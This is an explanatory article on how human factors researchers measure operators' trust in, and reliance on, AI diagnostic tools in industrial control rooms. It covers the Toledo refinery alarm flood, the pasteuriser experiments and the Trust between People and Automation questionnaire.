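# Measuring trust in AI diagnostics in industrial control rooms

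## Control-room diagnosis and the difference between trust and reliance

Operators in an industrial control room run a refinery, a power station or a chemical plant from screens, usually out of sight of the equipment. When something goes wrong, software may offer them a diagnosis, which is sometimes wrong. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have two main ways to find out whether operators trust such software. They give operators questionnaires, and they record what operators do. The two methods often give different results, partly because questionnaires measure trust, which is an attitude, while records of what operators do measure reliance, which is behaviour.

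### A fault seen from the control room

*Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes in detail the control-room operator's job during a fatal accident. At the Ohio refinery, one "board operator" normally monitored and controlled five process units and a flare from the control-room consoles during a 12-hour shift. Outside operators did the manual work on the equipment and kept in touch by radio. When a fault occurs, the board operator has to notice the problem, find the cause and correct it while the plant keeps changing.

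Alarms are supposed to help with this. An alarm is a sound and a flashing message that call for action, usually because a measurement has passed a set limit. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, every alarm should have a defined response, and the operator should have time to carry it out before things get worse. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) puts that time at about ten minutes on average, which includes assessing the situation, acting, and waiting for the reading to turn back.

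An alarm flood is a period with more alarms than the operator can handle. It usually starts when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes, and under the IChemE Safety Centre definition it ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. In January 2022, the Toledo refinery averaged about five alarms an hour. On 20 September 2022, its board operators received 3,712 alarms in about twelve hours.

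That evening liquid began to fill a drum that supplied fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m., and a board operator radioed the outside crew at 6:17. In those seven minutes, 55 alarms came in. One operator later recalled that "alarms are still just pouring in". The liquid came through a valve that a board operator had opened at 5:41. Despite the alarms, the night shift did not recognise the source. The CSB concluded that if they had done so and closed the valve, they could have prevented the accident or made it less severe. The fire killed two workers, who were brothers.

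An alarm indicates a symptom, and one fault can set off dozens of alarms. An AI diagnostic tool analyses the alarms and sensor readings together and gives a probable cause, such as "feed valve stuck open", often with a confidence figure such as 85 per cent. This figure is the software's estimate of the chance that the diagnosis is right, and it can be wrong. The operator has one diagnosis to judge instead of dozens of alarms, but must judge it within minutes.

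It is often hard to see how the software arrived at its answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, attribute this to the large amounts of data and complex algorithms behind current AI. They distinguish AI from older automation, which repeats tasks by fixed rules, but they think that research on trust in older automation still applies. Most of the concepts below come from that research.

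### What counts as trust, and what counts as reliance

The classic definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. The agent can be a colleague or a piece of software. An operator who can read a valve's position off a gauge known to be sound does not need to trust a tool about it, because its position is not uncertain. A participant in an experiment who loses nothing when the simulated plant explodes is not really vulnerable, which is why Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, advise researchers to build some uncertainty and risk into the task.

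Other writers have defined trust as a willingness to act, or even as the act itself. Lee and See separate these concepts using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour of acting on the system's output. What people say they would do with a tool is a reliance intention. The questionnaire item "Would you follow this advice?" measures that intention, which may not match their trust or what they eventually do.

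Kohn and colleagues use "reliance" more narrowly, for leaving a system alone while it signals nothing, and call acting on an alarm or a recommendation "compliance". The broad sense is more useful for a diagnostic tool, since an operator relies on the tool both by acting on the cause it identifies and by doing nothing because it shows no fault.

Suppose the tool displays "feed valve stuck open, 85 per cent". The operator on shift has seen it misname two faults this month and has little trust in it. But fifty alarms are waiting, a proper check means sending someone outside, and closing the valve has little downside, so he closes it. On another night, a colleague gets the same message. She has found the tool right all year and trusts it over her own first guess, but she is busy with a compressor that has just tripped, and by the time she can act on the message it is too late. Someone who saw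 only a log of their actions would wrongly conclude that he trusts the tool and she doesn't.

People's reliance on a system doesn't always match their trust in it. Kohn and colleagues think it highly likely that people rely on systems they distrust, for instance when their workload is high or their training poor. Lee and See give two reasons why operators leave a trusted system unused: they lack the time to engage it, or engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

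### From beliefs to behaviour

Kohn and colleagues use a model of trust inside organisations, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995, to identify where in this process a given measure applies. Trust is one of the model's six components.

The process starts with beliefs about how trustworthy the other party is. Mayer's model has three of these: ability, integrity (whether the other party keeps to principles one accepts) and benevolence (whether its motives line up with one's own). They suit a colleague better than a computer. Lee and See therefore match them with three properties of automation:

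- *Performance* is what the system does and how reliably. For a diagnostic tool, this is mostly how often the named cause has turned out to be right.
- *Process* is how the system works, and whether its method suits the situation. An operator might ask whether software that learned from steady running can cope with a start-up.
- *Purpose* is what the designers built the system for, and whether people are using it for that. Software has no motives, so the designers' intentions have to stand in for benevolence.

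A person's propensity to trust, a general tendency that exists before any contact with the particular system, affects how far these beliefs turn into trust. Trust is a readiness to act rather than an action, and perceived risk affects whether the person goes on to act. An operator who trusts the tool may follow it when a mistake means an hour of off-grade product, but not when it means a fire. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on themselves instead when they see the risk as high.

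If trust outweighs the perceived risk, the person makes themselves vulnerable to the system, which Mayer calls "risk-taking in relationship". In a control room, this might mean closing a valve based on the system's diagnosis. The outcome, good or bad, changes the person's beliefs about the system, and the cycle starts again.

This feedback can be incomplete in practice. An operator who overrules a diagnosis and clears the fault some other way may never find out whether the tool was right. The model also omits workload and the operator's confidence in their own diagnosis. Lee and See list both among the influences on behaviour other than trust, and such influences are their main reason for not defining trust as behaviour. If trust were defined as following the tool, operators who followed it more often because a flood of alarms left no time for checking would appear to trust it more.

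Mayer and his co-authors defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention than Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude. According to Li and colleagues, writers on trust between people tend to describe it as a willingness, while writers on automation tend to describe it as an attitude. The difference matters when choosing a questionnaire because the two definitions lead to different questions.

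### Too much trust, too little, and the right amount

Operators need appropriate reliance rather than high trust for its own sake. This means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

Two older terms, from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), apply to automation in general. *Misuse* is relying on automation inappropriately, often because the user has gone outside the conditions it depends on. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Disuse* is rejecting automation that would have helped, as operators in some paper mills did with automatic controllers.

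Automation bias is a form of misuse that is directly relevant to diagnosis. According to Li and colleagues, people with this bias rely on a system's recommendation instead of searching carefully themselves, and may ignore information that contradicts it. In a control room, an operator might read "feed valve stuck open" and never check the flow reading that rules it out. An example of disuse is algorithm aversion, which they describe as a scepticism towards algorithms that often appears in decision tasks.

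Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust above the system's capability overtrust, and trust below it distrust. They also define *resolution*, which is how finely trust tracks capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts a tool that is right 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time. Their term *specificity* describes whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. A tool might be very good at diagnosing stuck valves and very bad at diagnosing drifting sensors, and an operator whose trust is specific would accept its valve diagnoses but check everything it displays about sensors.

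An operator's trust in a diagnostic tool can be well calibrated even when some of their reliance on it is inappropriate. Suppose a tool names the right cause in 90 faults out of 100, and an unaided operator does so in 70. If the operator cannot tell the tool's good diagnoses from its bad ones, the best policy is to follow it every time. That policy produces ten cases of over-reliance, none of which shows that the operator trusts the tool too much. A single case of following a wrong diagnosis is therefore weak evidence of overtrust. The evidence is stronger if readings that refuted the diagnosis were on the screen and the operator had time to look at them. Experiments also have to include wrong diagnoses, because careful and credulous operators can produce identical records when every diagnosis is correct.

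### Where a person's trust comes from

Hoff and Bashir (2015) divided trust in automation into three layers after a systematic review of experiments. Zhang et al., who used the model to study automated vehicles, describe the dispositional layer as an enduring tendency to trust automation that varies with factors such as culture, age and gender. It corresponds roughly to the propensity in Mayer's model. The situational layer depends on the circumstances; Pearson et al. (2016), for example, examined workload and perceived risk as situational influences on trust in human and automated sources of information. The learned layer comes from knowledge and experience of the system.

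The evidence that people with trusting dispositions are more likely to miss a system's errors is poor. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. This result comes from one condition of the experiment, in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. Lee and See call it unexpected and tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

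An operator's general disposition to trust has the most influence at the start, and its influence fades with experience. A questionnaire that operators fill in before using the tool therefore mainly measures attitudes they already had. To find out how using the tool changed their trust, a researcher needs to measure it again afterwards.

Workload can affect operators' trust in a diagnostic system, and it can also push them to follow the system regardless of trust. If operators follow more diagnoses when an experimenter raises the alarm rate, the experimenter cannot tell from that alone which of the two has happened.

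### What the measures capture

Kohn and colleagues collected thirty measures of trust in automation and assigned them to the components of Mayer's model. They fall into three families.

| Family | Examples from a control room | Link of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Ratings of the tool's reliability; ratings of one's own trust in it | Beliefs about trustworthiness, propensity to trust, trust |
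| Behaviour | Share of diagnoses followed; checks before acting; overrides | Risk-taking in relationship |
| Physiology | Eye movements, skin conductance, heart rate, brain activity | Trust; with skin conductance and heart rate, also perceived risk; with brain activity, also beliefs about trustworthiness |

Self-report is the only family of measures in the table that covers propensity, and it is the most direct way to measure trust itself. Its drawbacks are practical, since operators must either stop work to answer, which changes the task, or answer from memory at the end. The most common instrument is one that researchers wrote for their own study, often a single question. The 12-item Trust between People and Automation scale is the most common of those with a published source.

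Behavioural measures capture every decision without interrupting the work, but risk and workload also affect those decisions. Response times can be hard to interpret too. Researchers treat quick acceptance of a recommendation as a sign of trust, but they also treat a slow reaction to an event the automation should have handled as a sign of trust, since it suggests the person was not watching. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on reaction time as mixed and recommend pairing any behavioural measure with self-report.

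They favour eye tracking among the physiological measures, reasoning that people look more often at a system they do not trust. They advise against using skin conductance or heart rate variability as a main measure until researchers have validated them further, because both have had limited success in practice.

A questionnaire also has to be reliable and valid. It is reliable if its items agree with each other (internal consistency) and the same people get similar scores on another day (test-retest reliability). Lee and See report that Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, a questionnaire about trust in other people, scored 0.76 for internal consistency and 0.56 for a retest seven months later, where 1 would be perfect. A questionnaire is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Questions about how modern the tool looks could be very reliable and still have no validity as a measure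 of trust.

The last choice is which participants use which version of the tool. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one condition, such as a tool with or without a confidence figure, and the researcher compares different people. The groups may differ in their disposition to trust from the outset, so the design needs random assignment, enough participants, and a questionnaire that works the same way in each group. In a within-subjects design, every participant sees every condition, and the researcher compares each person's responses across conditions. This largely cancels out differences in disposition, but trust learned in one condition carries over to the next. An operator who uses the faulty version first brings that experience to the good one, so researchers vary the order from person to person.

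## The pasteurisation plant experiments

In the 1980s, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray studied trust with a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. A few people ran the plant many times, sometimes with faults in it, and repeatedly rated how much they trusted its pump. John Lee and Moray then used a similar simulation to work out when operators hand control to automation and when they take it back. Kohn and colleagues treat this work as the real start of experimental research on trust in automation. Lee and Moray's papers came out in 1992 and 1994, but Muir and Moray did not publish their earlier experiments until 1996.

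### The plant and its faults

Jieun Lee (2020) reprogrammed the plant to repeat Muir and Moray's experiment and describes it in detail in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows into a main vat. A pump sends it to a heater, and a three-way valve then sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the main vat, and hotter milk, which has burnt, goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible while keeping about 500 litres in the main vat. If the vat runs dry, the plant shuts down.

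In Jieun Lee's version, the operator always sets the flow and temperature of the steam by hand, but can choose how to run the pump. In manual mode, the operator types in a target flow rate. In automatic mode, a controller matches the pump rate to the flow of milk into the plant. John Lee's plant had three automatic controllers, and his operators chose between manual and automatic control for each one.

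The faults affected the pump and its display. The pump could respond exactly as requested, deliver 10 per cent too much every time, or miss the target by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The display could be accurate, or wrong in either of the same two ways. If an operator asked for 20 litres a second while both constant faults were present, the pump would deliver 22 and the display would show 24.2.

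Every participant completed nine conditions, which combined three kinds of pump response with three kinds of display. Each condition took one session of four runs, and each run had 80 time steps. Before that, participants trained for at least eight sessions and had to keep their score above 80 per cent for four runs. One person needed 17 sessions to meet this requirement. The experimenter warned participants that equipment problems might affect some plants, but did not say which faults were present in any session.

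### Rating trust and timing automatic control

After every run, participants answered the question "To what extent do you trust the pump?" by marking a 100-millimetre line that ran from "not at all" to "extremely high". They marked further lines to rate particular qualities of the pump, such as its predictability, and their trust in the display. Each participant gave 36 ratings of overall trust during the main experiment, enough to follow one person's trust from run to run.

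A single question is quick enough to answer repeatedly, but researchers cannot check its internal consistency. They can do so with the Trust between People and Automation scale, although few people would want to fill it in 36 times.

The measure of reliance was the share of each run that the pump spent in automatic mode. An operator who left it on automatic for 60 of the 80 steps scored 75 per cent. The score captures partial reliance, which a yes-or-no measure would miss.

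Time in automatic mode can still mislead as a measure of trust. Lee and See describe operators who knowingly gave up some production to learn how the system behaved, which changed their time in automatic mode without any change in trust. In Jieun Lee's version of the experiment, the trust question was about the pump but the behavioural record was about the pump's automatic controller, and someone could trust the pump completely and still prefer to run it by hand.

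### How trust falls and recovers

John Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reported four experiments with the pasteuriser. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. Because of this inertia, a rating taken straight after a fault would miss part of the fall in trust, and one taken straight after a repair would miss part of the recovery.

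In a later review, John Lee and Katrina See distinguished acute faults from chronic ones. After an acute fault, which goes away, trust falls and then recovers. Under a chronic fault, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. If a pump always delivers 10 per cent too much, for example, an operator who wants 20 litres a second can ask for about 18.2. Trust can then grow again even though the pump is still faulty.

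An operator cannot compensate like this for a random fault. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large, constant one did. The size of a fault is therefore a poor predictor of how far trust will fall.

They also report that a first-order differential equation can describe how trust changes. In discrete form, such an equation can be written as

$$T_t = T_{t-1} + k\,(T^* - T_{t-1})$$

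where $T_t$ is trust after trial $t$, $T^*$ is the level at which trust would eventually settle, and $k$ is the share of the remaining gap that closes in one trial. Suppose that trust starts at 8 out of 10, that a fault would eventually bring it down to 4, and that $k$ is 0.5. Trust then goes from 8 to 6, 5 and 4.5. The biggest drop comes first, and smaller ones follow. A person with a larger $k$ adjusts faster, which helps when the automation's performance has really changed.

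In the 1992 experiment, trust did not fully recover after the automation improved, possibly because the operators had switched to manual control. They could not see the automatic pump controller work while it was off, so they had little chance of finding out that it was working again. The same feedback loop can turn small differences in trust between operators into large ones. An operator who starts with slightly more trust may turn the controller on, see it work and come to trust it more, while one who starts with slightly less stays in manual mode and learns nothing about it.

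Operators did at least distrust the right equipment. A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce their trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. An average rating for "the automation" as a whole would not have shown this.

### Trust minus self-confidence

John Lee also asked operators to rate their self-confidence, meaning their confidence in their ability to control the plant by hand. In 1994, he and Moray published the rule that operators tend to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence is higher.

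His second experiment put this into a time-series model, which predicts each trial partly from the trials before it. A simplified version is

$$A_t = \varphi A_{t-1} + \beta\,(T_t - S_t) + b$$

Here $A_t$ is the percentage of time in automatic control on trial $t$, $T_t$ is trust and $S_t$ is self-confidence. The first term represents inertia, people's tendency to repeat what they did last time. The last term, $b$, is each person's bias towards automatic or manual control.

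For example, an operator might have $\varphi$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 10 and $b$ = 25 (invented values). She rates both trust and self-confidence out of 10. After the first trial she practises with the manual pump, and her self-confidence rises from 5 to 8.

| Trial | Trust | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence | Time in automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | +2 | 90% |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | −1 | 60% |
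| 3 | 7 | 8 | −1 | 45% |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | −1 | 38% |

Her reliance settles at 30 per cent. Her trust in the automation never changed, but a researcher who had only the last column would probably conclude that she had lost it. Because of inertia, she still spends most of trial 2 in automatic control, although her self-confidence is already higher than her trust. A colleague with the same ratings but a $b$ of 40 would settle at 60 per cent, and so would still mostly use automatic control. The rule describes a tendency, and some people will break it consistently.

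In John Lee's second experiment, the model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. The third experiment gave similar support under different faults, and the individual biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation. These high figures do not measure the share of reliance that trust explains, because past behaviour, self-confidence and individual bias also contribute to them. For people who seldom switch modes, predicting that they will repeat their last choice would already work quite well.

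Subtracting one rating from the other also assumes that a 7 for trust and a 7 for self-confidence are equally strong, which may not be true. The bias term can correct for a mismatch that stays constant for each person, but not for one that changes because people start using one of the scales differently halfway through.

Evidence from other tasks fits the idea. Lee and See describe a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In another experiment, researchers based the automation on participants' own behaviour so that it performed exactly as well as they did, but participants still had more confidence in themselves.

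### What happened when researchers repeated the work

Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it, and found that operators rejected automation they distrusted. The causal direction is not entirely clear, since people also come to trust a controller by using it and seeing it work.

Jieun Lee recruited twelve male students in Japan, more participants than the original experiment had, and analysed data from nine, excluding three who let the plant shut down. Trust and time in automatic control still rose together, but the correlation was only 0.31, so differences in trust could account for about 10 per cent of the variation in use. The students also used the automatic pump 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.67 per cent in the original experiment.

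Even the correlation of 0.31 is less reliable than it looks. Nine people gave 36 ratings each, and the analysis treated the resulting 324 pairs of trust and reliance values as independent, although ratings from the same person tend to be similar. Three of the nine never used automatic control during the experiment and another three always used it, so the reliance of these six did not change from run to run, even if their trust did. The correlation therefore mixes differences between people with changes within each person, and only the latter would show that a person relies more on automation when they trust it more.

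The three people who always used automatic control gave higher trust ratings than the three who always used manual control. Jieun Lee calls this difference significant, but the reported p-value is over 0.4, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. With three people in each group, it would be hard to tell whether there is a real difference.

The faults had a modest effect on trust in this replication. Average trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one, a statistically significant difference. Faults in the pump itself made no significant difference to overall trust. Trust averaged about 80 both when the pump worked exactly and when it had random errors, and about 76 when it had a constant 10 per cent error. This does not fit the earlier finding that unpredictable faults reduce trust more. In interviews afterwards, however, some participants could not tell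 pump errors from display errors, and three of the twelve had not noticed any errors. The faults may also have been harder to see because Jieun Lee had set the default flow at 20 litres a second, while the original plant's display showed 80.

The replication differed most clearly from the original in its findings on how trust develops. Muir had expected trust to rest first on a machine's predictability, then on its dependability, and finally on faith that it would cope with situations the operator had not yet seen. The original experiment found the reverse order, with faith coming first. In the replication, dependability was the best single predictor at every stage. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as "failed". In response to this failure, Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) set out to repeat the full experiment again in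 *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*

The failure is a good reason to stop relying on the faith-first sequence, but a much weaker reason to replace it with dependability. Each regression had only nine data points, and the ratings of predictability, dependability and faith overlapped heavily. In one check on the data from the first training session, predictability and faith together explained 84 per cent of the variation in trust, and dependability alone explained 80 per cent.

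There are at least two explanations for the much greater use of automatic control. Jieun Lee points out that people had become more used to automation in the three decades between the experiments. She also suggests that the students found manual control difficult and had little confidence in their ability to do it. Trust minus self-confidence would then have been high even for those with moderate trust. The interviews gave the second explanation some support, but it cannot be tested with the data because the questionnaire in that experiment had no questions about self-confidence.

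A pasteuriser experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in 2000, which Lee and See describe, also found a link between trust and delegation. Some participants could hand the pump to an automatic controller. Others could hand it to what they thought was another operator but was really the same controller. Trust dropped quickly in both groups when performance got worse. It was more closely related to the decision to delegate when participants believed they were delegating to a machine.

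### From controlling a pump to diagnosing a fault

The pasteuriser experiments provide their strongest evidence on how a trained person's trust changes over time, because dozens of runs can reveal a gradual recovery that a single questionnaire would miss. However, as in any within-subjects design, experience of one fault could affect reactions to the next. With only a handful of participants, the experiments also provide little evidence of how well the results would hold for other people, especially professional operators with years in a real plant.

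The stakes were also lower. Kohn and colleagues mention performance bonuses as the source of risk in pasteuriser research, and losing a bonus is a real loss but a small one compared with a refinery fire. Higher stakes may make professional operators less willing to rely on automation, even when they trust it.

The biggest difference is that the pump controller acts, while a diagnostic tool advises. Operators can see a tool's diagnoses even when they ignore them. If maintenance staff later confirm the true causes, an operator who distrusts the tool can find out that it has improved without relying on it first. Trust might therefore recover more fully than it did in the 1992 experiment, but that experiment cannot show whether it would.

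Time in automatic control has no direct equivalent for systems that give advice. A diagnosis may be on the screen for ten minutes while the operator ignores it, so display time does not measure reliance. Researchers instead have to look at each decision and whether the advice was right.

The findings on self-confidence are easier to apply to AI diagnostics. An operator who has just diagnosed several faults correctly may reject a tool's answer without trusting the tool less, and another may accept it because the fault is unfamiliar. To distinguish these cases from changes in trust, researchers need to ask operators how confident they are in their own diagnosis, preferably before showing them the tool's.

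Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. In the fourth experiment of his thesis, John Lee likewise found that operators monitored untrusted automation more often. For a diagnostic tool, the equivalent measure would be how often operators look at the underlying sensor readings before accepting the tool's answer.

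## The Trust between People and Automation scale

Muir and Moray wrote their trust question for one simulated plant. In 1996, four researchers at the State University of New York at Buffalo, funded by the US Air Force, began work on the Trust between People and Automation (TPA) scale, a questionnaire for automated systems in general. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how they built it, and the journal version followed in 2000. Other researchers call the scale the Trust in Automation Scale or the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, which can lead readers to confuse it with a different questionnaire named Trust in Automation.

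Jian and colleagues objected that earlier authors had chosen questions to fit their own theories of trust. They also thought nobody had tested the common assumptions that distrust is the opposite of trust and that trust in a machine resembles trust in a person. They took their method from a 1996 study of sitting, which had found that comfort and discomfort were separate concepts rather than two ends of one scale.

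### From 138 words to 12 statements

In the first study, seven graduate students of linguistics or English wrote down what they understood by trust and distrust, then marked 138 words as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The words came from dictionaries, thesauri and earlier questionnaires. The students considered trust between people, trust in automation, and trust in general.

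The researchers added 38 words from the students' descriptions and dropped 60. They report that 96 words remained, although 138 plus 38 minus 60 is 116. They dropped words that most of the students found unrelated to trust in all three contexts, and words such as "assertion" that some students linked to trust and others to its absence. But they kept words from earlier questionnaires even if the students saw no connection with trust. "Familiarity" stayed in because of this exception, and it later became the scale's weakest item.

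In the second study, 120 students in six groups rated the 96 words on a seven-point scale. In each of the same three contexts, one group rated how closely each word was related to trust and another rated how closely it was related to distrust. Words with high trust ratings had very low distrust ratings. Average trust and distrust ratings correlated at −0.96 for trust in general and −0.95 for both trust in people and trust in machines. Jian and colleagues concluded that distrust was the opposite of trust and that one scale could cover both.

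The three contexts also looked similar, with "trustworthy", "loyalty" and "reliability" among the five words closest to trust in each. "Familiarity" was in the top five only for automated systems, which was some reason to keep it. The researchers chose 15 positive and 15 negative words from the two extremes for the last study.

The 30 participants in that study compared every word with every other word. They rated each of the 435 pairs, such as "love" and "sneaky", from "totally different" to "almost the same". This took them between one and two hours.

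Jian and colleagues first tried factor analysis on the ratings from the second study. This method finds groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. It produced eight factors for trust in machines, which the researchers found hard to interpret. One problem is that two words can be equally close to trust without being close to each other. They therefore turned to cluster analysis of the 435 comparisons. Cluster analysis joins the most similar words first, then joins the resulting groups until all the words form a single tree. The tree had two main branches, one of trust words and one of distrust words. The researchers cut it at a lower level to get 12 clusters and wrote one statement for each.

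Some of the statements follow easily from their clusters. For example, the words deception, lie, falsity, betray, misleading, phony and cheat became "The system is deceptive". The link is less obvious for the statement that the system is reliable, which came from a cluster that included honesty, promise, friendship and love as well as reliability.

Five of the 12 statements express distrust. They concern deception, underhanded behaviour, suspicion of what the system intends or does, wariness, and harmful outcomes. The other seven concern confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

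### Calculating a score

To get a single trust score, the researcher first reverses the five distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, so that a 2 for deception becomes a 6. The score is the mean of all 12 values:

$$\text{total} = \frac{1}{12}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{5}(8-x_i)+\sum_{i=6}^{12}x_i\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the answer to item $i$, and the distrust items come first. The answers below are from an invented operator who has used a diagnostic tool for a month.

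| Item (in brief) | Answer | Value in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 2 | 6 |
| Underhandedness | 1 | 7 |
| Suspicion | 3 | 5 |
| Wariness | 5 | 3 |
| Harmful outcome | 2 | 6 |
| Confidence | 5 | 5 |
| Security | 4 | 4 |
| Integrity | 4 | 4 |
| Dependability | 5 | 5 |
| Reliability | 5 | 5 |
| Trust | 5 | 5 |
| Familiarity | 6 | 6 |

The values add up to 61, so the total score is 5.08. A researcher who forgot to reverse the distrust items would get 3.92 and might conclude that the operator was lukewarm about the tool.

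The alternative is to leave the distrust answers as they are and calculate two means. This operator's trust mean is 34 divided by 7, or 4.86, and the distrust mean is 13 divided by 5, or 2.6. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) notes that both scoring methods are in use.

The choice matters because very different operators can have the same total:

| | Trust mean | Distrust mean | Total |
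|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.42 |
| Operator B | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.42 |

A researcher with only the total scores would treat two operators with the same total as the same case, even if their trust in the tool differs. Operator A could be in their first week with the tool and have little confidence in it, but no reason to think it will mislead anyone. Operator B could be a veteran who has learned to trust its valve diagnoses but not its sensor diagnoses. A needs more experience with the tool, and B may not need anything.

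### Words in the studies, sentences in the scale

George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, which reviews questionnaires against a checklist of good practice, gives the TPA scale six points out of 13 (46 per cent). Its reviewers found no definition of trust in the paper, too few participants for the number of items, and no test of reliability or validity. They also point out that people in the development studies rated single words, while the finished scale consists of sentences. Jian and colleagues did not explain how they turned the words into sentences, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the sentences.

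This is a serious objection, because a word can be closely related to trust in general and still work poorly in a statement about software. Process engineers, for example, use "integrity" for the soundness of equipment, and the "safety integrity level" of a protective system is a grade for how dependably it must work. An operator could agree that a tool has integrity without thinking about its honesty.

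More worryingly, the reviewers also observe that the 12 statements seem to be based on the clusters for trust between people, which would mean that the researchers built a scale for machines from comparisons about humans. Judging by the 1998 report, Jian and colleagues probably used the right clusters but swapped two captions. The report's text pairs "fidelity" with "loyalty" for machines and leaves it alone for people, but the printed trees show the reverse. "Suspicion" has the same mismatch. Even if they did use the wrong clusters, the effect on the scale would have been limited, because the order of the words in the two trees was very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

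The lack of a definition of trust is harder to dismiss. In Mayer's terms, a statement about reliability expresses a belief about the system, while "I can trust the system" is closer to trust itself. Kohn and colleagues accordingly list the scale as a measure of both. An operator's score can rise because they see the tool as more reliable, even if they are no more willing to depend on it.

Jian and colleagues had not tested the sentences in their scale, which they called "proposed." They said others could validate it by making an automated system worse and seeing whether people both rely on it less and give it lower scores. Later studies have tested whether the scores fall.

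### How the scale performs with AI

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive validation of the scale. Its first two studies, in January 2023, tested the full scale on 540 people in the United States, 270 in each study. Participants read a short description of an AI system, in a better or a worse version, and then filled in the scale without having used the system.

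The first study varied performance. In the worse version of one description, an AI assistant recommended a phone plan that turned out to have poor reception and too little data. The second study varied integrity, and in the worse version the assistant put sponsored plans at the top of its list without telling the customer. Each participant saw only one version of one system, so each group had about 45 people.

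Afterwards, the participants rated three statements about whether they intended to rely on the system, such as whether they would follow its recommendation. McGrath and colleagues used regression to test how well they could predict these intentions. They started with age, gender, education, propensity to trust, and which version the person had read about, then added the trust score.

| System | What varied | Mean trust, worse version | Mean trust, better version | Variance in intentions explained without trust score | With trust score |
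|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Performance | 2.95 | 4.55 | 35% | 77% |
| Phone-plan assistant | Performance | 3.38 | 5.03 | 42% | 73% |
| Medical diagnosis app | Performance | 2.66 | 4.66 | 64% | 88% |
| Self-driving car | Integrity | 3.03 | 4.78 | 32% | 70% |
| Phone-plan assistant | Integrity | 2.83 | 5.09 | 54% | 74% |
| Flight-booking app | Integrity | 3.18 | 4.83 | 49% | 80% |

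The scale clearly separated good systems from bad ones, with very large differences of 1.5 to about 2.5 standard deviations. Its internal consistency was also high, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 out of a maximum of 1 in both studies.

Both results need some caution, because the descriptions differed so much that almost any sensible question about trust would have separated them. The results do not show whether the scale can detect a smaller difference that matters more in a control room, such as that between a diagnostic tool that is right 85 per cent of the time and one that is right 92 per cent.

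The percentages for intentions are probably too high as well, because participants answered the questions about intentions straight after those about trust, in the same format. Someone who has just said they can trust an assistant will want to be consistent when asked whether they would follow its advice. McGrath and colleagues call for studies that measure real behaviour.

In these studies, people who generally trusted other people mostly did not give the systems higher scores, but propensity to trust machines did matter. In the performance study, it correlated with trust at between 0.41 and 0.67 among people who had read about a good system, but not clearly among those who had read about a bad one. Researchers who want to account for operators' dispositions should therefore ask about trust in machines, but shouldn't expect the answers to explain much about trust in a tool that keeps failing.

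### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Jian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between trust and distrust ratings. This shows that the two words have opposite meanings, but not that people's feelings about a system fall on a single dimension. Each data point was a word, with an average trust rating from one group of students and an average distrust rating from a different group, and no one rated an actual system. Someone could still both trust and distrust the same system, just as people can both love and hate the same person.

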